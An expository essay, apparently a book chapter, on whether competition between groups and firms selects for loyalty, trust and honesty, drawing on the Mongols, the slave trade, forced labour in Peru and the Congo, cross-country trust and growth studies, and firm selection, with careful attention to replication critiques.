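Honesty within a group can make the group more dangerous to outsiders. Friar John of Plano Carpini, whom the pope sent to the Mongols in 1245, reported that they obeyed their masters more than any other people, rarely fought each other and left their carts unlocked. He also reported that they deceived foreigners and thought nothing of killing them. If a few men in a unit of ten fled from battle, the Mongols executed all ten.

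Genghis Khan built the Mongol army by breaking up the steppe tribes he defeated and spreading their men among new units. Obedience and loyalty to these units replaced loyalty to the old tribes. His family and their followers gained an empire that eventually stretched from China to eastern Europe, while their armies often massacred the inhabitants of cities that resisted. Carpini was one foreigner writing to warn Christian rulers of an invasion, so he may have exaggerated the army's discipline and cruelty.

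The Comanche had no single ruler, but their divisions rarely fought each other. In *The Comanche Empire* (2008), the historian Pekka Hämäläinen describes how they came to dominate the southern plains of North America in the eighteenth century by trading and by raiding for horses and captives. After making peace with the Spanish governor of New Mexico in 1786, they traded there while raiding settlements elsewhere, and in the nineteenth century they raided deep into Mexico. They traded with outsiders or raided them depending on which brought them more.

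Both peoples fit the model in which generosity and hostility evolve together. But neither case proves that loyalty won the wars, because both peoples were also expert horsemen facing divided opponents. Historians also write much less about loyal, warlike peoples who lost.

### How the slave trade rewarded betrayal

Ships carried about 12.5 million captives from Africa towards the Americas between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. At first, African states took most of the captives in wars and raids. They could exchange captives for guns, so a ruler who refused to sell people risked facing better-armed neighbours. Dahomey, for example, conquered the coastal kingdoms of Allada and Whydah in the 1720s and became a major seller of captives. The trade enriched African rulers and merchants, European traders and American planters. Rivalry between African states helped keep the trade going,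 even though they would have been safer if none of them had taken part.

The danger then spread within communities. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, point out that people could partly protect themselves by selling a neighbour to pay for a gun. Some Beafares, in what is now Guinea-Bissau, took in travellers from the interior, invited them to a party on a ship and sold them there.

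In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken just over 40 per cent of them, and enemies had captured just under 25 per cent in war. Relatives or friends had sold almost 20 per cent. Another 16 per cent had become slaves through the courts. Local leaders could obtain slaves this way by accusing people of crimes such as theft or witchcraft.

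The Mongols punished men who abandoned their comrades, but during the slave trade people could profit from betraying theirs. Anyone who trusted others too easily risked being enslaved, so parents had good reason to teach their children to be suspicious.

### Did mistrust outlast the trade?

Nunn and Wantchekon combined records of slaves' ethnic origins with a 2005 survey in which about 20,000 people in 17 African countries rated their trust in various people from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). Respondents from ethnic groups that had lost more people to slavery, relative to the size of their land, were less trusting. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to slavery was associated with about 0.15 points less trust in neighbours. Trust in relatives, local councils, their own ethnic group and other groups was also lower. But slavery explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in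 trust in neighbours.

Perhaps groups that were already distrustful had sold more people. Nunn and Wantchekon tested whether the trade caused the mistrust in several ways:

1. They adjusted for colonial rule, disease and earlier prosperity. The estimated effect on trust in neighbours did not shrink. It changed from −0.159 to −0.202 for each unit of exposure, which is about one standard deviation.
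2. They calculated how much unmeasured differences between groups would have to matter to explain the result away. The answer was 2.6 to 11.5 times as much as the measured differences, depending on the kind of trust and the adjustments.
3. They used distance from the coast to predict exposure. Slave ships bought captives at the coast, and most of the regions studied had no overseas trade before the slave trade. Distance should therefore affect trust only through slavery. This method gave an estimate of −0.245. In Asia and Europe, distance from the coast had no significant relationship with trust.
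4. They compared the exposure of a respondent's ancestors with that of the place where she lives now. People take their beliefs with them when they move, but leave local courts and governments behind. Ancestry mattered at least twice as much as location.

Mistrust would probably not last a century through inherited habit alone. Nunn's *History as evolution* describes a model in which some people copy the previous generation while others pay to find out what works best now. Suppose the right choice earns $10, the wrong one loses $10, finding out costs $2, and events that may change the right choice occur in one generation out of ten. About 56 per cent of people will then rely on copying. If everyone distrusted their neighbours when the slave trade ended, and trust was the better choice from then on, 56 per cent of the next generation would still be distrustful, but only about 10 per cent of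 the fourth generation would be.

Mistrust can last longer if it remains the sensible choice. Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that distrustful people may end up with weaker institutions, which make cheating easier and so justify their distrust. In this case, competition between groups may have created a bad equilibrium that has lasted for generations, although in theory it should eliminate such equilibria.

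The statistical evidence is less secure than it first appeared. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, warn that because neighbouring places resemble each other, 20,000 respondents provide far fewer than 20,000 independent observations. They compared pairs of unrelated, randomly generated maps using a common method that ignores this resemblance, and 38 per cent of the comparisons had a t-statistic above 2, which researchers usually call significant.

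Conley and Kelly then re-tested one main result from each of 30 studies of how history affects the present. The slavery result held after a simple adjustment for latitude and longitude. With a more flexible adjustment for location, its p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, rose to 0.58. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level. They stress that the effects may still exist. Slave raiding spread inland from the coast, so a flexible adjustment for location could also remove much of a real effect.

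Later surveys also give mixed results. Deconinck and Verpoorten (2012), in *Narrow and scientific replication*, confirmed the finding using 2008 data that covered two more countries. Zanella (2025), in a replication study also titled *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, reproduced the original results exactly but could not reproduce some of the central ones using surveys conducted after the original paper appeared. The evidence that the trade rewarded betrayal at the time is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it still makes people less trusting.

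### Forced labour in Peru and the Congo

Between 1573 and 1812, the Spanish authorities made more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. This system, known as the mita, benefited the crown and the mine owners. Melissa Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts just inside the mita's boundary with districts just outside, assuming they had otherwise been similar. Household consumption today is about 25 per cent lower inside the boundary, and the share of children with stunted growth is about 6 percentage points higher.

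Many people outside the boundary lived on or near large estates, whose owners also exploited local workers but had the influence to get roads built. The Spanish authorities had discouraged such estates inside the boundary because they competed with the mines for labour. Dell's study therefore compares two forms of coercion, of which the estates left behind more roads and schooling.

Conley and Kelly also re-tested this result, and its p-value rose from 0.001 to 0.32 after they adjusted for latitude and longitude. Their test bears on the estimate of how much poorer the mita makes people today, not on the evidence of suffering in the mines.

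Rivalry between European states helped King Leopold II of Belgium gain control of a huge territory in the Congo. A column on VoxEU explains how he exploited the mistrust between the British, French and German governments to obtain the Congo Free State as his personal colony in 1885. In return, he promised to end the slave trade and let people of all nationalities trade freely.

Leopold's administration granted private companies the right to extract rubber. *Blood Rubber* (Lowes and Montero, 2016) describes how the companies used violence and co-opted local chiefs to collect it. Villagers struggled to meet their quotas as wild rubber became scarce. Leopold and the companies took the profits.

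Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, compared people on either side of the old concession borders, which had little to do with earlier differences between the villages. People inside are now less educated, poorer and less healthy. Their chiefs provide fewer public goods and are more likely to have inherited their positions than to have won an election. But people inside are also more trusting, more cohesive and more willing to share income.

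This seems to contradict the finding that the slave trade made people less trusting. The results may differ because the slave trade let people profit by betraying each other, while the rubber companies threatened whole villages. Villagers who get little help from their chiefs may also depend more on sharing with each other. If so, greater trust between neighbours is partly a response to bad government and is not evidence that coercion did little harm.

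### When predation pays

Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that early states arose where crops were easy to seize. Grain ripens all at once, and farmers have to store it for months, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry the harvest away. Many roots and tubers are harder to seize because farmers can leave them in the ground until they need them, and because they are bulky and often rot soon after harvest.

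Mayshar and colleagues found that societies developed more levels of political authority where grain had a larger advantage over roots and tubers. More productive land in general did not have this effect, which counts against the usual theory that farming produced a surplus, which then supported rulers and officials. They used data on traditional societies and on changes in the crops available after Europeans reached the Americas.

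The Incas ate many potatoes, but they are not a clear exception, because they also grew maize and Andean farmers could freeze-dry potatoes, which made them almost as easy to store and tax as grain. A more serious difficulty is that Turchin and colleagues analyzed historical societies and found that higher farm yields did moderately increase later social complexity. The two studies measured different things, so the role of productivity remains uncertain.

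Taxable crops do not necessarily make farmers worse off. Bandits can steal grain too, and in Mayshar and colleagues' model even a selfish ruler can benefit farmers by keeping bandits away. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to stay will take less than a passing robber, because he wants a harvest to tax next year.

Predation also works better if the victims can't leave. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed in 1970 that states formed where deserts, mountains or the sea surrounded fertile land, because defeated farmers had nowhere else to go. A predator also needs to muster more force than his victims can, without using many resources to do it.

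An invented example shows how these conditions interact. A lord can earn $25 a year by trading with a farmer, or he can hire guards and rob her. She produces $100 worth of food and needs $30 of it to survive.

| The farmer's situation | Most the lord can take | Cost of guards | Profit from robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| She grows grain, is unarmed and has nowhere to go | $70 | $20 | $50 |
| She grows roots, and the guards can find only $20 worth | $20 | $20 | $0 |
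| She can move to a place where she would keep $80 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| She and her neighbours have weapons | $70 | $60 | $10 |

Robbery is more profitable than trade only when the robber can measure what people produce, deter them from fleeing and overpower those who resist. The rubber companies came close to meeting these conditions, because they could weigh the rubber, threaten people who fled and outgun those who resisted. Slave traders went further and seized the workers themselves. All three conditions would also hold for an emulated worker if somebody else controlled the hardware she ran on.

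### Does predation lose in the long run?

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that countries with extractive institutions, in which a small group holds power and uses it to take what others produce, eventually fall behind. In these countries, people who expect to lose their gains invest less, elites block inventions that threaten their position, and rivals fight over the spoils. These countries can grow for decades, as the Soviet Union did, but Acemoglu and Robinson think their growth cannot last.

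Some of the best-known evidence for the argument that extractive institutions discourage investment and innovation comes from a 2001 study by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. They argued that Europeans set up extractive institutions in colonies where disease killed many settlers, and that those countries are poorer today as a result. The economist David Albouy objected that the study assigned 36 of the 64 countries death rates from elsewhere because they had none of their own. Conley and Kelly found that adding three variables describing location cut the estimated effect by more than half and left it statistically insignificant. The argument remains plausible, but this evidence for it is weak.

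Even if extraction makes a country poorer, competition may take a very long time to remove it. The mita lasted 239 years, and the export of slaves from Africa went on for more than 400. A poor state can survive if its neighbours are equally badly governed or too far away to take advantage. Its rulers may also prefer a large share of a small income to a small share of a large one. The Congo Free State ended in 1908 when Belgium annexed it after foreign campaigners had publicised its abuses, not through defeat by a better-governed African rival.

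Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies had won more than three-quarters of their wars between states since 1815, and 93 per cent of those they started. They argued that elected leaders tend to start only wars they expect to win, because they fear losing office after a defeat, and that soldiers from democracies show more initiative in battle.

Michael Desch replied that many of these victories were mismatches, or were won by alliances that included dictatorships. When Alexander Downes reanalysed the data, counting draws and separating the states that started a war from those that joined later, he found no reliable advantage for democracies. Even if Reiter and Stam are right, much of the advantage they describe comes from choosing weaker opponents, which gives a government reason to answer to its own voters but not to spare weak countries.

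War can also strengthen cooperation among its victims. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer et al., 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more violence tended to join more community groups and behave more generously in experimental games. If attacks unite communities, they may also help those communities defeat their attackers later.

But people who stay and survive may differ from those who flee or die, and the extra cooperation seems to benefit mainly the victims' own group. Other wars have had the opposite effect. In Tajikistan, where neighbours often fought on opposite sides of a civil war, Alessandra Cassar, Pauline Grosjean and Sam Whitt found that people who had suffered violence trusted others in their communities less. As with the slave trade and the rubber concessions, the effect may depend on whether the danger came from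 neighbours or outsiders.

### Loyalty to insiders and treatment of outsiders

Competition between polities favoured obedience, courage, paying taxes and restraint towards fellow members. It also favoured treating ordinary people better where rulers needed their help and ordinary people could refuse to give it. Even loyalty spread only if the group's members won or lost together. Where people could escape danger by selling their neighbours, competition between states encouraged betrayal.

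A stronger group might trade with outsiders, absorb them, tax them or enslave them, depending on what it stood to gain. The most important exception is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income each year for sixty years, and they attributed it mainly to religious reformers' influence in Parliament. Britain was by then the world's strongest naval power and could afford the expense. The case suggests that a dominant state can choose to treat outsiders well, but it is not evidence that doing so helped Britain become dominant.

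## Trust and prosperity across countries and regions

War and conquest mostly rewarded loyalty to insiders, but commerce could reward cooperation with strangers, because a merchant who can safely deal with them has many more trading partners. The economist Kenneth Arrow suggested in 1972 that a lack of mutual confidence explains much of the world's economic backwardness. Researchers have since tested this idea by comparing incomes with generalized trust, the expectation that strangers, not just relatives or acquaintances, will behave honestly.

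### Three ways to measure trust

Most studies measure trust with one survey question, which asks whether "most people can be trusted" or whether you need to be very careful. In *Trust and Growth*, Zak and Knack (2001) report that the share of people who said most people can be trusted ranged from 5.5 per cent in Peru to 61.2 per cent in Norway.

People may differ in whom they think of when a survey asks whether "most people" can be trusted. Usually more than half of Chinese respondents say yes, but far fewer say they trust someone they have just met. Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel compared such answers in 51 countries and concluded that people in China and some of its neighbours tend to take "most people" to mean people they already know.

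Experimenters measure trust with the trust game instead of a survey. One player receives $10 and can send any part of it to an anonymous partner. The experimenter triples the gift, and the partner decides how much to return. Edward Glaeser and colleagues found that Harvard students who gave the trusting answer in a survey did not send noticeably more money, but did return more. The survey question may measure trustworthiness better than trust. The two measures agree better when whole countries are compared. Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin found that players sent more in countries where more people gave the trusting answer.

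Alain Cohn and colleagues tested honesty by observing behaviour rather than asking people about it. They handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries, and counted how many employees emailed the owner. About 40 per cent did so if the wallet held no money and 51 per cent if it held about $13. Employees reported more wallets in countries where people express more trust in surveys. China had one of the lowest rates, but when Chinese researchers repeated the experiment, they found that many employees who had not emailed the owner had kept the wallet safe.

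The *World Happiness Report* for 2025 found that finders returned lost wallets about twice as often as people expected. The three measures agree well enough to rank countries roughly, but they are least reliable where people show honesty differently, or understand "most people" differently, than people elsewhere do.

### How trust could make people richer

In Zak and Knack's model, savers have to invest through brokers who may cheat them. A saver can check on her broker, but only by working less. If she earns $30 an hour and spends four hours a month checking, the economy loses $120 of output a month, and she may still lose some of her savings. Where cheating is common and courts are weak, people save too little for the economy to grow, which Zak and Knack call a low-trust poverty trap.

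Trust can also save managers' time. Suppose a chief executive has 40 hours a week to deal with problems at her factories, and each problem takes an hour. If every factory sends her ten problems a week, she can run four factories. If she trusts the factory managers to settle five of those themselves, she can run eight. A talented executive can therefore build a larger company if she can trust her managers not to take bribes from suppliers.

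In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen tested whether trust is linked to delegation within firms, using data on almost 4,000 firms in 12 countries. They asked factory managers how much say they had over investment, hiring, production and sales. Firms with headquarters in more trusting regions delegated more, even compared with other firms in the same country. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed about half of the variation in delegation to trust.

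Working in firms that delegate may make people more trusting, or good courts may encourage both trust and delegation. To address these possibilities, the researchers compared foreign subsidiaries that operate under the same local conditions but have parent companies from different countries. In California, for example, a Swedish company's subsidiary would typically have more freedom than a French company's, because Swedes are more trusting. Delegation also rose with how much people in the parent's country trusted people in the subsidiary's country. This held when the researchers used religious similarity to predict trust between the two countries. But religiously similar countries may also have similar schools or business customs, which could make delegation easier for other reasons.

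### Comparisons between countries

Knack and Keefer (1997), in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, compared 29 market economies. Where the share of people who trusted others was 10 percentage points higher, income per person grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster between 1980 and 1992. Membership in clubs and associations, which the political scientist Robert Putnam had used to measure social capital, was not associated with trust or with better economic performance.

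Zak and Knack extended the comparison to 41 countries and the years 1970 to 1992. They estimated a coefficient of 0.063, so 15 percentage points more trust went with almost one percentage point more growth a year. Poor countries tended to catch up with rich ones only where more than about a quarter of people were trusting, as expected from the poverty trap.

However, half of their trust figures date from the middle of the period and the rest from later, so growth could have made people more trusting. Zak and Knack replied that countries' trust levels had barely changed between 1981 and 1990. They also used the share of Catholics, Muslims and Orthodox Christians in each country as an instrument, which is something that affects growth only through trust. This gave almost the same coefficient, 0.060. But a country's religion could also affect growth in other ways, such as through schooling or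 law.

The result also weakened with newer data. Niclas Berggren, Mikael Elinder and Henrik Jordahl looked at 63 countries over the 1990s and found an effect about half as large on average. The effect was no longer robust when they removed unusual countries, above all China. China had very fast growth and high survey trust, and the survey question is hardest to interpret there.

### Trust inherited from the old country

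A comparison between countries at one time can't separate the effects of trust from those of lasting differences such as climate or geography. Comparing each country with its own past would hold those differences constant, but nobody surveyed trust around the world before the 1980s. In *Inherited Trust and Growth*, Algan and Cahuc (2010) instead used the attitudes of Americans to estimate past trust in the countries their ancestors came from. If parents pass on their attitudes, Americans whose ancestors left Italy early in the twentieth century should reflect the trust of Italians at that time, and those whose ancestors left later should reflect more recent Italian trust.

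Algan and Cahuc used this method to estimate trust in 1935 and 2000 for 24 countries and regions of origin, adjusting for each respondent's age, education, income and religion. Americans of French descent had inherited slightly more trust than those of Swedish descent in the earlier period, but less in the later one. Changes in inherited trust explained 45 per cent of the differences in income changes relative to Sweden. They calculated that if each country had inherited as much trust as Sweden, incomes in 2000 would have been 6 per cent higher in Britain, 17 per cent higher in Italy and 69 per cent higher in Russia.

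They also calculated that African incomes would have been 546 per cent higher. To get this figure, they treated the whole continent as one country and assumed that a relationship estimated mostly in Europe also holds in Africa.

The estimates of past trust are also shaky. The researchers included origins with as few as 16 respondents, and Müller, Uslaner and Torgler (2012) warned in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, a comment on the original paper, that most of the 1935 estimates rest on tiny samples. Americans with several ancestries were counted under the one they felt closest to, a kind of self-selection that Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) highlight in *Migration and the epidemiological approach*. Some groups may also keep old attitudes longer than others. Nunn reports that people whose ancestors lived in places with a stable climate hold on to their traditions more, and that this is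 also true among the children of immigrants to the United States.

A more serious problem is timing. Algan and Cahuc adjusted for each country's earlier income, but they measured that income at least 65 years before the outcome and inherited trust at least 25 years before it. Anything that happened between the two measurements could have changed both trust and later income. Eder (2018), in *A replication of "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, used the same time lag for both and found no significant effect of trust on income. The original result is therefore not a secure basis for saying that trust causes growth.

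### European regions and Italian cities

Regions of one country usually have the same laws, so differences between them may reveal the effect of culture. Judges in southern Italy take longer over cases than judges in the north, although both regions have had the same legal system for 150 years. In *Culture and Institutions*, Tabellini (2010) studied European regions, using literacy in the late nineteenth century and the quality of political institutions in earlier centuries as instruments for culture.

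The 2005 version of Tabellini's paper covered 69 regions in eight countries. He scored each region's culture on trust, respect for others, a feeling of control over one's life, and a low value placed on obedience in children. Regions that scored higher were richer, even after he adjusted for schooling and for how urban they had been in 1850. He estimated that southern Italy would have grown almost half a percentage point faster each year with Lombardy's culture. Regions that valued obedience more tended to be poorer, although obedience has often helped groups win wars.

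Tabellini used two instruments, so he could test whether they gave consistent estimates, and they did. But when he repeated the test on slightly altered samples, the instruments failed it about 30 per cent of the time. His simulations also showed that the test would almost never detect a problem if both instruments were invalid. Both could be invalid, since regions that were badly governed in 1700 may also have ended up with worse roads.

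In *Long-Term Persistence* (2016), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales tested Putnam's claim that Italy's medieval city-states left a legacy of cooperation. They compared 5,368 towns and cities in northern and central Italy. Those that governed themselves in the Middle Ages now have 25 per cent more non-profit associations per person. They are also more likely to have an organ donation organisation, and their pupils cheat less in a national mathematics test. These signs of cooperation are strongest in cities that joined the Lombard League, an alliance that defeated the emperor in 1176, weaker in cities that stayed neutral, and weakest in cities allied with the emperor.

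These cities may always have been better places to cooperate. To test this, Guiso and colleagues used the fact that towns with a bishop found it easier to become independent, except in the south, where a strong Norman kingdom prevented any town from doing so. Towns that had a bishop early on have more civic life today in the north but not in the south, as we would expect if independence mattered rather than the bishops themselves. An earlier version of the study attributed at least half of the north–south gap in social capital to the south's lack of free cities.

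This is better evidence than a comparison of countries, but it concerns associations and cheating rather than income. Conley and Kelly's warning about neighbouring places also applies to these towns. Most of the free cities had given lifelong power to a single lord by the fifteenth century, so their form of government did not prevail over others, and if their norms survived, they outlasted the institutions that produced them.

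### Too little trust and too much

Countries where people trust each other more tend to be richer, but the most trusting people in a country don't tend to be richer than others there. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso explain why with a simple model in *The Right Amount of Trust* (2009, revised and published in 2016). Suppose an investor has $100. An honest partner returns 20 times the square root of the amount she invests, so $49 brings back $140, while a dishonest partner keeps everything. Seventy per cent of partners are honest, but she may believe the share is higher or lower.

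| Share of partners she believes are honest | Amount she invests | Her average final income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 |
| 20% | $4 | $124 |
| 70% | $49 | $149 |
| 100% | $100 | $140 |

A person does best when she correctly judges how trustworthy others are. If she trusts too little, she misses good opportunities, and if she trusts too much, she loses more to cheats.

Butler and colleagues analysed 102,298 survey responses from 32 mostly European countries, where people rated their trust from 0 to 10. Income peaked at a rating of about 7. People who answered 0 earned 14 per cent less than those at the peak, about as much as they would lose by not going to college. People who answered 10 earned 7.3 per cent less than those at the peak. More trusting people were also more likely to have been cheated by banks, shops or repairmen.

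Prosperity may make people more trusting, but that can't easily explain why income falls at the top of the trust scale. Butler and colleagues also used the persistence of trust across generations to separate cause from effect. They estimate that a person in a country with an average trust of 5 would earn most with a trust level of 6.7. Like the wallet results, this suggests that people are usually too suspicious.

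In these findings, trust and trustworthiness have different effects. A country as a whole benefits when its people are trustworthy, but an individual gains by trusting more only up to the point that her neighbours' honesty justifies. Cheats do best of all in the model because they keep both the investor's money and the profit, so honesty still needs courts, reputation or conscience to protect it from free riders.

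### Kinship, clans and corporations

Suspicion of strangers can coexist with strong cooperation among relatives. In a 2019 paper, Benjamin Enke measured how tightly societies were organised around kin, using the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of the traditional customs of more than a thousand societies. His measure was based on whether people lived in extended families, stayed with their parents after marriage, traced descent through one parent only and belonged to local clans. People whose ancestors lived in societies with tight kinship trust insiders much more than outsiders, care more about loyalty to their community than about universal moral rules, and rely more on shame and revenge than on guilt.

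Jonathan Schulz and colleagues proposed a cause in *Science* the same year. The Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, began banning marriage between cousins in late antiquity and had extended the ban to sixth cousins by the eleventh century. The researchers argued that the ban broke up clans and forced people to look for spouses, partners and friends outside the family. Populations that had spent more centuries under the Western Church had looser kinship ties, showed more trust and fairness towards strangers, and conformed less. The pattern also appeared among regions within European countries and among the children of immigrants.

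The *Atlas* describes customs that may have changed long ago, although Duman Bahrami-Rad, Anke Becker and Joseph Henrich found that its entries agree fairly well with modern household surveys. The effects of the Church's marriage rules are harder to separate from those of western Europe's other distinctive features, such as its law, towns and schools. The link from family structure to prosperity is also doubtful. Tracy Dennison and Sheilagh Ogilvie reviewed research on the European habit of marrying late and living in small households, and found no evidence that it had caused economic growth. Some of the regions where the habit was strongest developed slowly.

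Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini use kinship to explain why China and Europe took different paths after about 1000 CE. In China, clans settled disputes, looked after the poor and paid for schools. This took little formal enforcement, because relatives knew and felt loyal to each other. In Europe, unrelated people formed corporations such as guilds, monasteries, universities and self-governing towns, which relied more on written rules and formal penalties. Each arrangement encouraged the morality it depended on. Children who grew up in a clan learned that they owed most to their kin, so outsiders remained hard to deal with and the clan stayed useful. In *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), Greif, Tabellini and Joel Mokyr extend the argument by connecting Europe's corporations to the Industrial Revolution.

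Greif and his co-authors describe two self-sustaining ways of cooperating, but for centuries neither displaced the other, so the case does not so far show selection between equilibria. China's richest regions may have been as prosperous as Europe's well into the eighteenth century. The two systems also differed less sharply than this description suggests. Madeleine Zelin's history of the salt merchants of Zigong describes Chinese businesses that raised capital from unrelated investors, often with the help of trusts owned by lineages. Clans have not always held back modern growth, either. Yusheng Peng found that Chinese villages with strong kinship networks had more private businesses during the market reforms of the late twentieth century, when the law gave owners little protection.

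### Has trust spread?

Cultural group selection requires that groups following a norm do better and that the norm becomes more common as a result. If the people of a trusting village earn twice as much as their neighbours, but have no more children, attract no migrants and have no imitators, trust will be no more common in the next generation. The studies of income and growth address only whether trusting groups do better.

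Population growth is currently reducing the share of people who live in high-trust societies. The Nordic countries, where trust is highest, have fewer than two children per woman, while populations are growing fastest in sub-Saharan Africa, where few survey respondents say they trust strangers. Higher incomes now help a norm spread only by attracting migrants or imitators.

Countries show little sign of imitating their trusting neighbours. In the United States, the share of people who trust others fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018, and a Pew Research Center study published in 2025 again found 34 per cent. Danish trust rose from 47 per cent in 1979 to 79 per cent in 2009, but Kim Mannemar Sønderskov and Peter Thisted Dinesen attributed much of the rise to better Danish public institutions. Algan and Cahuc suggest a similar explanation for Sweden, which had severe labour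 conflicts in the early twentieth century before unions and employers reached a settlement.

Trust, like a rule against stealing, does little good to someone who adopts it alone. Companies can partly overcome this problem by applying their own rules abroad. Bloom and colleagues found that foreign subsidiaries delegate the way their parent companies do, even when all the subsidiaries' managers are local. This spreads a way of running a firm, but nobody has shown that the employees then become more trusting outside work.

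The evidence on migration is stronger. John Helliwell, Shun Wang and Jinwen Xu used polls from more than 130 countries and found that migrants' trust mainly reflects the country where they now live, with their country of origin having about a third as much influence. People who move from a distrustful country to a trusting one therefore tend to become more trusting, as the theory requires.

Migrants can affect their hosts too. A 2020 review of 87 studies by Dinesen, Merlin Schaeffer and Sønderskov found slightly lower trust in more ethnically diverse places. Bloom and colleagues point out that as workers move to a trusting region, house prices rise until moving there no longer pays. Only about 3.7 per cent of the world's people live outside the country where they were born, according to United Nations estimates for 2024, and many of them did not move to a more trusting country.

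## Evidence on whether markets select honest firms

If competition between groups still makes people more honest, the effect should be easiest to find among firms, because firms fail and copy each other much faster than trust spreads between countries. About half of new American businesses close within five years, while a useful custom would have needed centuries to spread through New Guinea's clans. Firms also need cooperation, since employees can free-ride on their colleagues' work.

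### The selection argument

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that managers can't reliably pick the most profitable action when they don't know how their choices will turn out. Economists can still predict what kinds of firm will remain, because those that make losses disappear whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving.

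In Alchian's scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection. Firms copy what successful firms have in common, and a firm that copies imperfectly sometimes finds an improvement by accident. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals to survive. An industry full of cheats can therefore last a long time if no honest firm enters and outperforms them.

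Luck can also be mistaken for merit. Alchian borrowed an example in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A century-old company known for its honesty may also have survived by luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many honest companies failed.

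Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the argument in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They described firms as collections of routines, which are habitual ways of hiring, pricing, checking quality or handling complaints. Employees learn many of these on the job, and nobody could write them all down. Profitable firms expand, which makes their routines more common, while unprofitable firms look for new routines.

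Selection among firms, as among other groups, can spread honesty only if some firms stay more honest than others, honesty helps firms survive, and firms pass it on. Passing it on is difficult because a company opening a branch can send managers and manuals but, unlike a firm of emulated minds, can't copy its best team. However, companies started by a firm's former employees are something like its offspring. Steven Klepper found that early Detroit carmakers founded by former employees of leading firms tended to outlast other newcomers. The founders may have brought good routines with them, although leading firms may also have attracted abler people.

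### Selection on profit

Suppose one bakery makes a loaf for $1.00 and can charge only $1.30 because it has a rival next door. Another spends $1.50 on each loaf but can charge $2.00 because it is the only bakery for miles. The second bakery is less efficient but earns 50 cents a loaf instead of 30, so it is more likely to survive if both sell the same number.

Most data on firms record revenue but not prices, which makes it hard to separate the effects of efficiency and strong demand. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), studied American plants that made simple products such as concrete and bread, for which they had both quantities and prices. Plants that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so measures based on revenue understated their advantage. Efficiency and strong demand each helped a plant survive, and earlier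 studies had understated both effects by mixing them together.

Honesty could raise a firm's profits by cutting the cost of supervision or by attracting customers who will pay more to a seller they trust. But a misleading label can also attract customers willing to pay more, so the survival of profitable firms is not in itself evidence that honest ones survive.

### How German dye makers won

The chemist William Henry Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in London in 1856, but by 1914 German firms made more than three-quarters of the world's synthetic dyes. In *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2003), Johann Peter Murmann explains how this happened:

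1. Germany had no national patent law until 1877, so many German firms could enter the industry by copying foreign dyes. Patents protected some British and French firms from this kind of competition at home.
2. Most of the German entrants failed. Survivors such as BASF, Bayer and Hoechst kept costs down and later built their research laboratories.
3. The successful firms lobbied for better chemistry teaching and for a patent law that suited them. The universities then trained more chemists for the firms to hire.

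This is one of the clearest cases of selection among firms, because routines differed, persisted, affected survival and attracted imitators abroad. But the winning trait was a way of organising people. Smaldino (2014), in *The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits*, argues that theorists have focused too much on how cooperative individuals are, and that many of a group's advantages come from how its members' different roles fit together. A dye company needed chemists, patent lawyers and salesmen who could use each other's work, and it could have these without being more honest than its rivals.

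The German firms' record on honesty is mixed at best. After the First World War, American officials accused the firms' agents of bribing dyers in textile mills, though the officials had just seized German property and had reason to justify it. In 1925 the leading firms merged into IG Farben, which used concentration camp prisoners as forced labour at Auschwitz during the Second World War. Competition in the dye trade didn't cause that crime, but the abilities that had made the firms successful with textile mills were equally useful to the Nazi government.

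### Do honest cultures pay?

Large American companies often list integrity among their values on their websites. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found in *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015) that these advertised values were unrelated to performance. They then used surveys in which employees said whether managers' actions matched their words and whether managers were honest and ethical in business. Firms that scored higher were more productive, more profitable and more attractive to job applicants.

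We would expect this if integrity helps a firm but any firm can claim to have it. However, the surveys came from firms that had applied to be rated as good places to work, and employees may think better of their managers when business is going well. The researchers also found that companies listed on the stock market had more trouble maintaining integrity than privately owned ones. Going public, one of the main ways for a firm to grow, may therefore weaken the culture that helped it succeed.

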